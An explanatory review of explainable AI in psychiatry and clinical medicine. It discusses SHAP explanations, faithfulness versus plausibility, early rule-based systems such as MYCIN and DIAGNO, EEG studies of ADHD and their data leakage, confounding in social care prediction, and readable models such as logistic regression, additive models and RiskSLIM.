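# Explainable AI in psychiatry and clinical research: using explanations without mistaking them for understanding

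## What it means to explain a clinical AI model

Explainable artificial intelligence is a field of research that tries to show why an AI model produced a particular output. In medicine, the output may be a diagnosis, a risk score or a recommended treatment. The field exists because many of the most flexible models are too complex for anyone to follow, and clinicians hesitate to act on outputs that nobody can explain. Some researchers build models simple enough for people to follow. Others keep the complex model and add a second program that generates explanations for its outputs.

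Suppose a psychiatrist in an adolescent clinic opens a fifteen-year-old's record and finds a depression risk score of 0.62 with a bar chart beside it. The chart starts at 0.20, the model's average output for the clinic's patients. Poor sleep adds 0.25, earlier self-harm adds 0.12, missed school adds 0.08, and a supportive home subtracts 0.03, which brings the score to 0.62. Software can turn such a chart into a sentence for the patient. *AI Applications Integrating Legal and Regulatory Perspectives in Mental Health*, a systematic review, gives the example "Your sleeping patterns accounted for 60% for this prediction". In this hypothetical case, sleep does account for about 60% of the rise above the average.

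The psychiatrist can learn two things from the chart: how far this patient's score sits above the average, and how one method divided the difference among the inputs. The method in this case is SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), which *An interpretable XAI deep EEG model for schizophrenia diagnosis using feature selection* applies to brain recordings. SHAP writes the model's output as a base value plus one contribution for each input:

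f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M

The bars add up to the score even when the score is wrong. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* that an explanation of this kind describes how the model behaves, and can be read causally only if the model itself is causal. A long bar for sleep does not by itself mean that poor sleep is causing the depression, or that treating the insomnia would lower the risk.

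The psychiatrist needs a chart because the model is *opaque*. *Explainable artificial intelligence for mental health through transparency and interpretability for understandability* (Joyce, Kormilitzin and colleagues, 2023) uses "opaque" or "black box" for a model whose computation is too complex for anyone to readily describe why it gave its output. Deep neural networks are its standard example. A *readable model*, such as a short scoring rule, has a structure and calculation that a person can follow directly, so the calculation is itself the explanation. The literature calls this intrinsic interpretability. An opaque model needs a separate method, applied after training, to explain its output, and the result is a *post-hoc explanation*. The psychiatrist's chart is also a *local* explanation, because it concerns one patient's score. A *global* explanation describes the model's behaviour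 across patients, for instance by ranking inputs by their average influence. Sleep might top that ranking and still have almost no effect on a given patient's score.

### Matching the model and convincing the reader

A post-hoc explanation is computed separately from the model's prediction, so it can misrepresent how the model made that prediction. *Faithfulness* is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. *Plausibility* is how reasonable the explanation seems to the person reading it. An explanation can have either one without the other. Psychiatrists already associate poor sleep with depression, so a chart that shows sleep as a major factor will look right to them even if the model relied mostly on something else. A faithful chart might show the clinic's postcode as the largest factor, which would look absurd, but the psychiatrist would have learned something important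 about the model.

Studies that ask clinicians to rate an explanation mostly measure plausibility. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, five clinicians from one institution rated SHAP explanations on seven items, with mean scores between 3.60 and 4.60, and found that the top-ranked inputs fitted their clinical experience. The researchers warn against taking this as evidence of clinical benefit. *Proposed Comprehensive Methodology Integrated with Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a paper on detecting breast cancer from blood samples, is less careful. It says clinicians can rely on a model's forecasts when its explanations agree with their own thinking, though it also grants that such explanations only approximate the model. A reader prone to confirmation bias would look for the same agreement.

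How much a clinician can check depends partly on the type of data. Cinà and colleagues give the example of an explanation method that highlights the kidney on a scan. The radiologist recognises the kidney but cannot tell whether the model responded to the organ or to an irrelevant pattern in the same pixels. Unlike a single pixel, each input in a health record has a meaning of its own, and Cinà and colleagues argue that a clinician who sees body mass index and glucose singled out may be able to judge from that whether the output is sensible. This is a fair point about records, but it holds only if the method singled out the right inputs.

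An explanation creates *false transparency* when it gives readers the impression that they understand a model without showing how the model works. Joyce and colleagues tie a tool's trustworthiness to how far people can rely on it and so spend less effort overseeing and verifying it. False transparency can lead people to reduce that effort without good reason. *Trust* here is an attitude, the expectation that the model will help in an uncertain situation, while *reliance* is behaviour, the extent to which the model changes a person's decision. A psychiatrist may say they trust the score but never act on it, or distrust it and still admit the patient because the number is now in the notes.

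### Early systems that physicians could follow

People wanted clinical programs to explain their conclusions before today's opaque models existed. In the 1970s, a group at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics for patients with severe infections. According to Fagan, Shortliffe and Buchanan (1980), in *Computer-Based Medical Decision Making*, the group chose symbolic reasoning largely because it believed that physicians would accept a program only if it could meet a particular standard, that it "should be able to explain how and why a particular conclusion has been derived". MYCIN used if-then rules that the group drew from specialists in infectious disease. Under one rule, treatment should cover the organism bacteroides if the culture came from blood, the organism is associated with significant disease, it entered through the gut, and the patient is a compromised host.

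To advise on a patient, the program started from the goal of prescribing a therapy and looked for rules that reached a conclusion about it. It then looked for other rules that would settle the premises of those rules, and put a question to the physician where no rule could help. It kept a record of how it had applied the rules, and its explanation facility drew on that record. A physician who asked for reasons therefore got the steps that the program had really taken. (Joyce and colleagues describe MYCIN's developers as preferring decision trees. Fagan and colleagues describe separate rules that the program chained together for each case.)

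Spitzer and Endicott (1975), in *Computer Applications in Psychiatry*, describe DIAGNO, a set of decision-tree programs for psychiatric diagnosis. The programs asked true-or-false questions about a patient's symptoms and history. Each answer ruled out one or more diagnoses and determined the next question, much as a clinician narrows down a differential diagnosis. Fleiss, working with Spitzer, Endicott and another colleague, compared the tree with Bayesian classification, which gave each diagnosis a probability, and discriminant function analysis, which measured how far the patient lay from each diagnostic group. The tree agreed with clinical diagnosis as well as these statistical methods did on patients who resembled those in the development sample, and did better on patients from a wholly new population. Spitzer and Endicott explained that statistical methods take their constants from one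 set of patients and pick up the chance features of that set along with the real pattern. But they were judging their own program, and Joyce and colleagues read the comparison as showing no clear winner on performance. On that reading, the tree was preferred because its data, structure and computations corresponded closely to what clinicians knew.

Even a rule that anyone can inspect may be hard to follow. DIAGNO I, the first of the series, tested for psychosis by setting thresholds on nine ratings, including grandiosity, social isolation and alcohol abuse. It added some of the ratings together and joined the conditions with "and" and "or". Psychiatrists would recognise every term, but few could apply the rule to a patient without pencil and paper.

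### The framework of Joyce and colleagues

Researchers now use "explainable" so loosely that Joyce and colleagues propose replacing it with "understandable", which they can define. In their framework, TIFU (Transparency and Interpretability For Understandability), a trustworthy model must be valid, reliable and understandable, and an understandable model must be both transparent and interpretable. They split the model into two stages. The first turns the inputs x into features f(x), and the second computes the output from those features, so that y = g(f(x)).

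A model is transparent if its inputs and features correspond closely to how people already understand the same information, or if the relationships among them have a clinical meaning. Joyce and colleagues illustrate this with a model that takes a patient's age and score on a cognitive test. The model is transparent if its features are those two numbers, or if a feature is an explicit formula such as age plus the square of the test score. If the features are computed in a more complicated way, someone has to show that they separate patients as an expert would. For example, they should place a younger person with a low score, who may have a disorder of premature onset, apart from an older person with the same score.

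Interpretability concerns the second stage, and a model needs to meet only one of three conditions:

- *Function:* a person can describe the computation in g well enough to understand the outputs as transformations of the inputs.
- *Structure:* a person can describe the parameters of g and give them a clinical interpretation.
- *Presentation:* a person can explore how the output changes with the inputs, for example by adding or removing a symptom on a screen and watching the probability move.

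Logistic regression, a standard statistical model that weights and sums its inputs, meets all three. Joyce and colleagues expect most complex models to depend on presentation. The framework is most lenient here, because a model that passes on presentation alone can count as understandable and still be opaque. A clinician who moves sliders on a screen learns how the model behaves at the points she tries, but not how it computes, and it may behave quite differently for a combination of symptoms she did not try.

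The transparency requirement constrains deep learning more. Joyce and colleagues apply it to a study that used brain scans to identify people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Two of the study's three designs fail because they passed the scans through layers of a neural network, which produced features that had no meaning a clinician could recognise. The third design used a separate classifier for each anatomical region to produce a value proportional to the probability that the region was pathological. This design passes because a psychiatrist can make sense of a list of regions and their values, even though the processing behind each value is elaborate.

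Based on this case, Joyce and colleagues recommend that researchers who need an opaque method to reduce a scan to features use it only for that step, then give the features to a readable model for the diagnosis. They also discuss studies that try many algorithms on a large survey and then ask which inputs mattered to the best one. They would treat that exercise as exploration and have the researchers build a readable model from only the inputs it identified. They acknowledge that choosing inputs and fitting the final model on the same patients is circular and will make the model look better than it is. Their answer is to test the readable model on new patients, which researchers should do anyway.

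### What researchers have meant by "explainable"

Joyce and colleagues searched PubMed for papers from January 2018 to 12 April 2022 to see how psychiatric researchers used the term. They found 10 reviews and 15 original studies. For each original study, they recorded whether it defined explainability, whether it evaluated the explanations by how people might use or understand them, and whether it used its chosen method in place of a definition.

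| Type of data | Papers | Defined explainability | Evaluated explanations for human use | Let the method stand in for a definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroimaging and EEG | 8 | 1 yes, 1 partly | 0 yes, 3 partly | 8 |
| Survey data | 6 | 2 yes, 2 partly | 5 yes | 2 |
| Physiological measurements | 1 | 1 yes | 1 yes | 0 |

Ten of the 15 papers treated explainability as whatever their technique produced, usually a ranking of inputs by importance. Most of these were imaging studies. None of the eight imaging studies fully evaluated its explanations for human use, while five of the six survey papers did. The column's standard is easy to meet, since a paper could pass by considering how people might understand the output, without testing it on clinicians. Part of the gap is probably because questionnaire items are already in words, so researchers can show them to a psychiatrist with little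 further work. The imaging studies also relied most on deep learning, so the models that most needed explaining had the least evidence that people could use the explanations.

Later and larger searches suggest that the weakness extends well beyond psychiatry, though they disagree about its size. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, started from 18,254 papers in all fields and found 128, or 0.7%, that tested their explanations on people. They looked for human testing only in papers whose titles or abstracts contained phrases such as "user evaluation", so they will have missed studies that described it differently, perhaps a good many. Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, screened papers by hand and found 82 user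 studies in healthcare alone. The rate in medicine is evidently higher than 0.7%, since 16 of the 61 studies reviewed in *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* included a structured test with human readers.

The quality of the tests is also a concern. Suh and colleagues found that 13 of the 128 papers they reviewed did not report how many people took part, and that many used college students in place of doctors or pilots. Some studies mainly asked participants whether the output seemed explainable, which measures plausibility. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues report that researchers still have no agreed framework for such evaluations, and that the methods' value has yet to be shown in practice.

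### Why psychiatry is a hard case

When a model flags a tumour on a scan, a pathologist can check the result by examining the tissue. Psychiatry has few biological markers that could provide a similar check. Its diagnoses are based on symptoms, which overlap between disorders. Joyce and colleagues describe the relation between diagnoses and biology as many-to-many, meaning that one disorder may involve several biological processes and one process may contribute to several disorders.

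Symptoms overlap between disorders, which makes a list of reasons for a diagnosis harder to interpret. Joyce and colleagues use the illustration that 80% of people with psychosis have abnormal beliefs, but a clinician has to reason from the belief to the diagnosis. In a clinic with 100 patients, 10 might have psychosis, eight of them with abnormal beliefs, and six patients with severe depression might have abnormal beliefs too. A patient with abnormal beliefs would then have psychosis in 8 cases out of 14, or 57%, and the figure would change with a different mix of patients. A bar chart of reasons for a single diagnosis leaves out the comparison with other disorders. For diagnosis, Joyce and colleagues recommend a presentation that weighs the candidate disorders against each other by how well each accounts for the symptoms and how common it is.

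Checking a model also requires a standard to compare it with, and the developers of the DIAGNO programs used clinicians' diagnoses. In a validity study of 100 patients, *DIAGNO II* reported that the program agreed with clinicians about as well as clinicians agreed with one another. *Can the Computer Assist Clinicians in Psychiatric Diagnosis?*, a later study of DIAGNO III, found that the program and a therapist gave the same diagnosis in 65 of 100 cases. Agreement rates can't establish who was right in the other 35. Spitzer and Endicott had taken up computer diagnosis because psychiatrists' own diagnoses were so unreliable.

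Psychiatric diagnoses cannot be checked against a tissue sample, which limits both a model trained on them and any explanation of that model. If clinicians tend to diagnose depression in patients who complain of poor sleep, the model will learn to do the same, and a perfectly faithful chart of what influenced its predictions will show a long bar for sleep. A psychiatrist will find the chart convincing because it matches how psychiatrists already diagnose, but the match does not show whether those diagnoses were right.

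## Deciding what the explanation is for

*Artificial Intelligence-Based Methods and Omics for Mental Illness Diagnosis* (Santos de Oliveira, dos Santos Rodrigues and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons for wanting explanations in psychiatry. They can expose bias in a model, pick out subtle patterns that clinicians miss and support a clinician's judgement. Clinicians also have to justify diagnoses to families, regulators and insurers. The review presents all of these as benefits of the same methods, but an explanation that serves one purpose well can fail at another. For example, a faithful chart of a model that has learned psychiatrists' habits is valuable to a researcher who suspects this, but much less useful to a psychiatrist deciding how to treat a fifteen-year-old.

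### Four purposes

Developers looking for errors in a model need explanations that are faithful, not just plausible. They would want to know, for instance, if the clinic's postcode was driving the depression score. They also need explanations for many patients, including those the model got wrong, because an error that affects a small group may not show up in an average. Explanations only show which inputs moved the scores, so developers still have to count the model's mistakes.

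A faithful explanation is not enough for discovering patterns in data, because it describes the model and the researcher wants to learn about patients. A pattern may come from the way a hospital keeps its records, or from a few unusual patients, and a faithful explanation will still include it. The model therefore has to predict well for new patients, and the pattern has to appear in enough patients and again in another group. Measurements of genes, proteins and metabolites make this especially hard. Santos de Oliveira and colleagues note that one sample can yield thousands of measurements, many of which rise and fall together, so it is difficult to tell which of them contributed to a prediction. Such data also lead researchers to use deep networks, which can detect weak signals but are the hardest models to explain.

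A clinician deciding about one patient needs an explanation of that patient's score, and it should help her notice when the score is wrong. If she knows that a new baby has been keeping the family awake, which the record does not mention, a chart showing that the score is based on poor sleep gives her a reason to discount it. A sound prediction is enough for choosing whom to assess first. But to choose a treatment, such as an antidepressant, she needs to know what would happen to this patient with and without it, and she can't learn that from an explanation of how a model predicts depression.

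To justify a decision to others, a clinician has to give the reasons she acted on. If the psychiatrist admitted the patient because of what the parents told her, even an accurate chart of the model's inputs doesn't justify the decision. If she acted on the model's score, the parents can fairly ask how well the model works for children like theirs. To answer, she would need the model's results on other children, which this child's chart doesn't show.

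### The hope for child psychiatry

Roessner, Rothe and colleagues (2021), in *Taming the chaos?!*, made an early and ambitious case for explainable AI in child mental health. Mental disorders have many interacting causes, change as a child develops, and differ widely among people with the same diagnosis. Psychiatry still has few biological markers despite years of brain imaging. Roessner and colleagues proposed combining the usual questionnaires, tests and interviews with social media activity, health records, genetic data and readings from wearable sensors. They argued that analysing so much data would take sophisticated methods such as machine learning, but that researchers could rarely explain the patterns an opaque model found. They suspected that this was the main reason such methods had achieved so little in psychiatry. Explainable AI, they argued, would show which inputs contributed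 most to a classification, and so help researchers predict who would fall ill and design prevention for them.

They also conceded that explainable AI on its own "cannot provide causal mechanistic insights" into how the brain produces a behaviour, and proposed combining its results with experiments on cognitive and neural mechanisms. This is reasonable, but most of the explanation would then come from the experiments. If a model showed that a certain brain signal helps to identify children with a disorder, an experimenter would still have to alter the signal, or the process behind it, to learn whether it contributes to the disorder. They were less careful a few sentences later, where they expected explainable AI applied to everyday data to "clearly advance our understanding of the mechanisms" of mental disorder.

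A follow-up editorial in 2024 was much more cautious about treatment, arguing that AI analysis across studies of psychotherapy for children is unlikely to succeed in the foreseeable future. These studies are laborious to run, so their samples are small. They also select participants more strictly than studies of diagnosis do, and the same therapy varies between therapists, unlike a drug, which is identical in every tablet. Many children enter therapy because their parents or professionals insist on it, and hardly anyone has studied how that affects the outcome. The editorial still supported explainable AI as a tool for clinicians and researchers, but argued that they cannot rely on it to understand a child's situation for them.

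The two positions are compatible, because the earlier hopes rested mainly on diagnosis and risk prediction, where researchers can collect more data. But families who come to a clinic want to know what will help, and researchers have the least data on that.

### Brain recordings and ADHD

Roessner and colleagues illustrated their case with a study co-written by two of them. In *Deep Learning Based on Event-Related EEG Differentiates Children with ADHD*, Vahid, Bluschke and colleagues (2019) tried to recognise attention deficit hyperactivity disorder from electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity at the scalp. They had recordings from 144 children: 52 with the inattentive form of the disorder, 48 with the combined form, which adds hyperactivity and impulsivity, and 44 healthy controls. Each child watched for a white square and pressed a button when they thought 1.2 seconds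 had passed, up to 300 times. Vahid and colleagues trained EEGNet, a small neural network designed for EEG, on all the children but one, tested it on the remaining child, and repeated this for every child.

On average, the network assigned 39% of a child's trials to the correct one of the three groups, compared with 33% for guessing. Individual children's figures ranged from 1% to 99%. Vahid and colleagues then ran new analyses on only the 57 or 58 children (the paper gives both totals) whose trials the network had classified significantly better than chance. In these analyses, the network separated controls from the inattentive group with 83% accuracy and from the combined group with 80%, but it could not reliably tell the two forms of the disorder apart.

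These higher figures are weak evidence of how the network would do in a clinic. To know that the network had classified a child well, the researchers had to know the child's diagnosis, which a clinic does not have when it needs the test. Vahid and colleagues state that the method failed for many of the children and that they do not know why. *ADHD/CD-NET*, a 2023 paper on a later network, omits that warning and lists the 83% as the lowest deep learning result in a survey of "exceptional performance".

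To explain the network, Vahid and colleagues drew saliency maps, which are heatmaps of the inputs that mattered most. For each electrode and moment, they calculated the gradient ∂S/∂x, which is how much the network's score for a group (S) would change if the signal there (x) changed slightly. They averaged the maps over all the trials in a group and rescaled the result to run from 0 to 1. The brightest period fell between 100 and 200 milliseconds after the square appeared, when the brain is filtering what it sees and directing attention to it. A separate analysis traced the activity in that period to areas towards the back of the head that other researchers had linked to ADHD.

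The result is plausible, and Vahid and colleagues used it to suggest that clinicians should pay more attention to basic perception when making a diagnosis. The map is weak support for that suggestion. Rescaling gives every map a point with the value 1, so even a network that had learned nothing would produce a bright spot. The high accuracies that made these maps seem worth interpreting came from children chosen because the network did well on them. Vahid and colleagues also acknowledge that earlier studies that measured the same early brain responses directly did not always find a difference between children with ADHD and controls. The map is acceptable as a source of hypotheses, but it gives clinicians no reason to change how they assess a child.

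Vahid and colleagues did test the network on children who were not in the training data. Many later studies cut each recording into short segments and shuffled them, which put segments from the same child in both the training and the test data. Geethapriya and Pattabiraman (2026), in *Subject-independent classification of ADHD from pediatric EEG*, measured the effect. They used public 19-electrode recordings of 121 children, 61 of them with ADHD, made while the children counted cartoon characters. They trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier, on the strength of each frequency band at each electrode. Its accuracy was 90.0% on shuffled segments and 65.6% when they kept all of a child's segments in either the training or the test data. Geethapriya and Pattabiraman think the classifier had learned to recognise individual children from stable traits such as skull thickness and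 electrode contact.

Aggul (2026), in *Window leakage in clinical EEG machine learning*, found the same fault with a different classifier. On the same children, balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates for patients and controls) fell from 95.6% to 61.0% when the children used for testing were excluded from training. In 149 adults, 100 of them with Parkinson's disease, it fell from 92.0% to 56.2%. Both studies exposed the fault by changing how they divided the data. An explanation of the faulty classifier might well have missed it, because a model that recognises individual children also uses their brain signals, so its chart could look sensible.

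Geethapriya and Pattabiraman's best model on unseen children, a small convolutional network that learns its own filters from the raw signal, classified 72.7% of segments correctly. It flagged 88% of the segments from children with ADHD but also 47% of those from healthy children, so they propose it for screening at most. To explain the model, they used DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, and averaged the size of each electrode's contributions over time. Three frontal electrodes and a central one had the highest averages, at 0.086 to 0.095, compared with about 0.04 at the back of the head. This pattern agrees with earlier ADHD research, and they take it as a sign that the network uses plausible brain signals rather than artefacts of particular channels.

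That inference is too quick, since blinks and eye movements also reach the frontal electrodes, and children with ADHD may well move their eyes differently during a counting task. Vahid and colleagues removed eye movements in a separate step, while Geethapriya and Pattabiraman describe removing only segments with gross artefacts. They do say that their attributions prove nothing about biological causes, and that they had no external validation because all the data came from one clinic.

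### Mortality in severe mental illness

Banerjee (2024), in *Generating Complex Explanations for Artificial Intelligence Models*, used explanations explicitly to find hypotheses. Banerjee used the records of 1,706 patients with schizophrenia from an English mental health trust to train and test a model that predicted which patients had died since their first referral. The inputs included age, diagnoses, medicines, self-harm and lack of family support. An autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its inputs, reduced them to 10 numbers. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, made the prediction from those numbers. Its AUC was 0.80, meaning that it ranked a randomly chosen patient who had died above a randomly chosen survivor 80% of the time. Banerjee tested it on patients set aside from the same trust but did not validate it externally.

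The explanations contrast the two classes, death and survival. Banerjee took a patient's record, set one or more yes-or-no inputs to "yes", then set them to "no", and recorded the difference in the predicted probability of death:

Δ = f(x with the chosen inputs at 1) − f(x with the chosen inputs at 0)

Everything else in the record stayed the same. After repeating this for every patient and every combination of up to three inputs, Banerjee looked for large differences on a heatmap and put them into words. For example, the model predicted a low risk of death for one patient "because the patient has self-harmed before" and because they had taken antipsychotics. The prediction would have been different without these characteristics.

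Only 11 patients had that combination, and one of them had died. In another explanation, the model predicted a higher risk of death for people who had respiratory disease, took blood pressure medicine and had certain personal risks. No patient in the data had all three, so the prediction came from inputs that Banerjee had switched on artificially. The explanation may describe the model accurately without containing any information about patients.

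In a logistic regression on the same records, Banerjee also found that the combination of a past suicide attempt and newer antipsychotics was, unexpectedly, associated with lower mortality. When Banerjee removed the 539 living patients who had both and refitted the model, suicide attempts were associated with higher mortality. This was almost inevitable, because every remaining patient with both had died. The result shows that the removed patients produced the original association, but it does not explain why they survived. Banerjee suggests that they may have received especially good care after the attempt. Another possible explanation is that people who live longer have more time to accumulate entries in their records, since the model did not predict death within a fixed period.

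Banerjee describes the method as a way to generate hypotheses, says it should not guide clinicians' decisions, and admits to making many comparisons without correcting for them. Without that caution, a psychiatrist who read that a patient was at low risk because of self-harm could take it as advice about that patient and do serious damage.

### Children in social care in Wales

In *Machine learning for prediction of childhood mental health problems in social care*, Crowley, Parkin and colleagues (2025) wanted a tool that would help social workers see which children might need referral to specialist mental health services. They linked 18 sets of Welsh health, education and social care records for 26,820 children who had been in contact with social care and were aged 10 to 17 at some time from 2013 to 2020. A child counted as having a mental health problem if a doctor had diagnosed one, or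 if the child had received specialist services or was waiting for them. About 20% of the children met this definition.

The models used 158 inputs, from age and school exclusion to hospital diagnoses and parents' drinking. The best model used gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Its AUC was 0.75, against 0.72 for logistic regression, and the confidence intervals overlapped. Crowley and colleagues estimated both figures by repeatedly holding back part of the Welsh data, and they list the lack of external validation as a limitation.

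They explained the gradient boosting model with SHAP, averaging the size of each input's contribution across children. Age contributed most, followed by being a looked-after child, misusing substances, a fixed-term exclusion from school, and having a parent with mental health problems. Social workers would find this list largely plausible.

The list does not show the model's worst failure, which Crowley and colleagues found by counting errors in each ethnic group. The model identified none of the Black children with mental health problems in the test data. There were only 45 such children in the whole cohort, so a test set of one-fifth would include about nine. But the model also missed many children in every other group. Crowley and colleagues had adjusted the logistic regression to give more weight to children with problems, but their software didn't let them do the same for gradient boosting.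 The logistic regression had a better balance between identifying these children and correctly ruling out the others. For a tool meant to find children who need help, that balance probably matters more than a difference of 0.03 in AUC.

### Why a strong predictor need not be a cause

In the UK, a looked-after child is one in the care of the local authority, often with foster parents. Looked-after status ranked second of the 158 inputs and raised the predicted risk. The ranking does not support the conclusion that care harms children's mental health, or that keeping children out of care would protect it.

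Authorities take children into care because something has already gone badly wrong at home. Imagine 1,000 children known to social services, 200 of whom have suffered severe neglect. The authority takes 150 of those 200 into care, along with 50 of the other 800. Suppose care helps the neglected children, so that 30% of those in care develop a mental health problem, compared with 40% of those left at home. Among the other 800, the rate is 10% whether or not they are taken into care.

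| | Severely neglected | Others | Total with a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked after | 45 of 150 | 5 of 50 | 50 of 200 (25%) |
| Not looked after | 20 of 50 | 75 of 750 | 95 of 800 (12%) |

Looked-after children have twice the rate of mental health problems, even though care lowered the risk for the children who needed it. A model without good information about neglect will correctly use looked-after status as a strong sign of risk, because the status helps predict who has a problem. A faithful SHAP chart will show a long bar for that status, in the direction of higher predicted risk. The Welsh model had an input for whether abuse or neglect was the reason a child needed support, but a yes-or-no entry cannot capture how severe the neglect was or how long it lasted.

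The same association could arise because Crowley and colleagues could count only the problems that services had identified. A looked-after child probably meets more social workers, doctors and teachers who might notice distress and arrange a referral, so the model may partly be predicting whose problems get noticed. The study used only events recorded before a child's first recorded mental health problem, but this does not show which came first, because a child can be unwell for years before anyone records it. A school might exclude a boy for behaviour that a psychiatrist later recognises as part of a disorder, in which case the disorder led to the exclusion.

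Some of the other results would make bad advice. For example, children who had missed dental checks or immunisations had a lower predicted risk of mental health problems. Crowley and colleagues suggest quirks of the data, links with other protective factors, or chance. Children whom services rarely see may also be less likely to receive a diagnosis. The study's design may have contributed too. It recorded whether a child had *ever* missed a check, and it followed children without a mental health problem to the end of their records but stopped earlier for the rest. Longer records have more chances to include a missed check.

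Salih, Menegaz and colleagues (2024) warn against this mistake in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Paediatric*, noting that an explanation can show that a variable affects a prediction of child wellbeing without showing that changing the variable would improve wellbeing. The term "risk factor", which Crowley and colleagues use throughout, makes the mistake easier because some readers take it to mean a predictor and others a cause. To find out how care affects mental health, researchers would have to compare children with similar histories who did and did not enter care. They could test whether extra support helps looked-after children by offering it to some and not others and comparing the results.

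A social worker can still use looked-after status to decide whom to refer for assessment, because a referral depends only on who is likely to have a problem. Once a child is in the clinic, the psychiatrist has to work out what is wrong and what would help, and looked-after status may be irrelevant to both.

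## Choosing between a readable model and an explained black box

Crowley and colleagues had two models of nearly equal accuracy for the Welsh children, one that needed SHAP to explain it and a logistic regression that anyone can work through with a calculator. But a clinic that chooses a readable model may lose some accuracy, and it can still draw the wrong conclusions from the model.

### One patient's risk, worked by hand

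Suppose the adolescent clinic replaces its opaque depression model with a logistic regression on four inputs. The new model multiplies each of the fifteen-year-old's values by a weight and adds the results to a starting value. The weights below are invented. In practice, software would choose them by fitting the model to past patients.

| Input | Patient's value | Weight | Contribution | Odds ratio |
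|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | | −2.0 | |
| Poor sleep (1 = yes) | 1 | 1.1 | +1.1 | 3.0 |
| Earlier self-harm (1 = yes) | 1 | 0.9 | +0.9 | 2.5 |
| School days missed last month | 6 | 0.1 | +0.6 | 1.1 per day |
| Supportive home (1 = yes) | 1 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.67 |
| Total (z) | | | 0.2 | |

The total is on a scale called log odds, and the model converts it to a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.2)) = 0.55

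Joyce and colleagues suggest that natural frequencies may suit clinicians better than probabilities, so the screen might show "55 out of every 100 patients with the same answers" instead of "55%".

The odds are the probability of having depression divided by the probability of not having it. Raising e to the power of a weight gives the odds ratio, the number by which that input multiplies the odds. Poor sleep triples the odds here, but not the probability. If this patient slept well, z would be −0.9 and the risk 29%, so poor sleep raises the risk to 55%. For a patient with zeros everywhere else, it raises the risk from 12% to 29%.

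The psychiatrist who knows that a new baby is keeping the family awake can set sleep to zero, get 29%, and judge where between the two figures her patient belongs. She could rerun an opaque model with the same change, but with the readable model she can also see that the rest of the calculation stays the same.

### Curves and point scores

Logistic regression gives each input one weight, so the twentieth missed day of school adds exactly as much as the second. A generalised additive model replaces each weight with a curve:

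g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_p(x_p)

For a yes-or-no outcome, the left side is again the log odds. β₀ is the starting value, and each f is a curve that software fits to the data. To follow a prediction, a reader finds the patient's value on the horizontal axis of each graph, reads its contribution off the vertical axis, and adds up the contributions as before.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes such a model, built to predict which patients with pneumonia would die so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. The data covered 14,199 patients, 1,542 of whom died, with 46 inputs for each patient. The model's curve for age is flat up to 50, rises slowly to 66 and steeply to 90, then levels off, a shape that a single weight could not describe. In an earlier study, medical experts had divided age and other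 measurements into bands by hand. When Caruana and colleagues used those bands instead of free curves, the AUC fell by about 0.01.

They also added 10 terms for pairs of inputs, and a reader can inspect each term as a heatmap. One heatmap showed that cancer raised the risk most in the youngest adults.

The graphs also exposed oddities in the records. The heart rate curve was flat from 40 to 120. No patient had a recorded rate in that range, apparently because staff had entered normal rates as zero. Patients with no result for blood urea had a lower predicted risk, probably because doctors don't order the test for people who look well. To that extent, the model's predictions reflected doctors' judgement. *Beyond Explainability* (Hackstadt, 2026), an opinion piece, describes a similar fault in a commercial sepsis model, which based its warnings on signs that clinicians already suspected sepsis,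 such as a test they had ordered. That model was a black box, and finding the problem took an outside investigation.

An additive model can also grow too large to read. Caruana and colleagues used 3,956 inputs for a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Nobody could examine thousands of graphs, so they printed the six largest contributions for each of three patients. Such a display is no more complete than a post-hoc chart, but its numbers are the ones the model added up to make its prediction.

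Short scoring rules go to the other extreme. They give whole-number points for a few questions, and doctors have devised hundreds of them by hand. A program called RiskSLIM finds them from data by searching for whole-number points between −10 and 10 that minimise

average error + λ × (number of inputs used)

The error term grows as the predicted probabilities get further from the patients' actual outcomes, and λ sets how much accuracy the designers will give up to drop one input. The search is slow because the points must be whole numbers. Fitting a logistic regression and rounding its weights is quicker but tends to give a less accurate rule.

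Ustun and colleagues (2017), in *JAMA Psychiatry*, used RiskSLIM to revise the World Health Organization's questionnaire for spotting ADHD in adults. The program selected six questions from a 29-question form, using answers from 337 people whom researchers had also interviewed for a diagnosis. With the results weighted to match the general population, the scale identified 91% of people with ADHD and wrongly flagged 4% of the others, with an AUC of 0.94. The researchers then tested it on 300 other people, who were either patients seeking assessment at a New York clinic or primary care controls. It still identified 92% of cases, but it wrongly flagged 26% of people without ADHD, and the AUC fell to 0.83. People who ask for an ADHD assessment probably have similar complaints whether or not they have the disorder. The journal has since published two corrections to the paper's results.

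### Asthma in the pneumonia model

The pneumonia records came from a mid-1990s project meant to lead to a clinical trial of machine learning for deciding which patients to admit. The project's most accurate models were neural networks. Another program learned if-then rules from the same patients' data, including one that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

The researchers took the rule to the project's doctors. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an AAAS conference abstract, reports that the doctors thought the pattern was probably real, even though they consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia. Because of that danger, hospitals admitted patients with asthma at once, usually to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others. A model that used this pattern to decide whom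 to admit would have sent patients with asthma home, even though their lower death rate was the result of being admitted and treated.

The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have fixed this, for instance by removing asthma from the inputs, but they abandoned the networks because they couldn't tell what else might need fixing. Pregnant women, for example, might also have had quick and aggressive treatment, and a network might have learned to recommend sending them home. The team used logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could correct that by changing one number.

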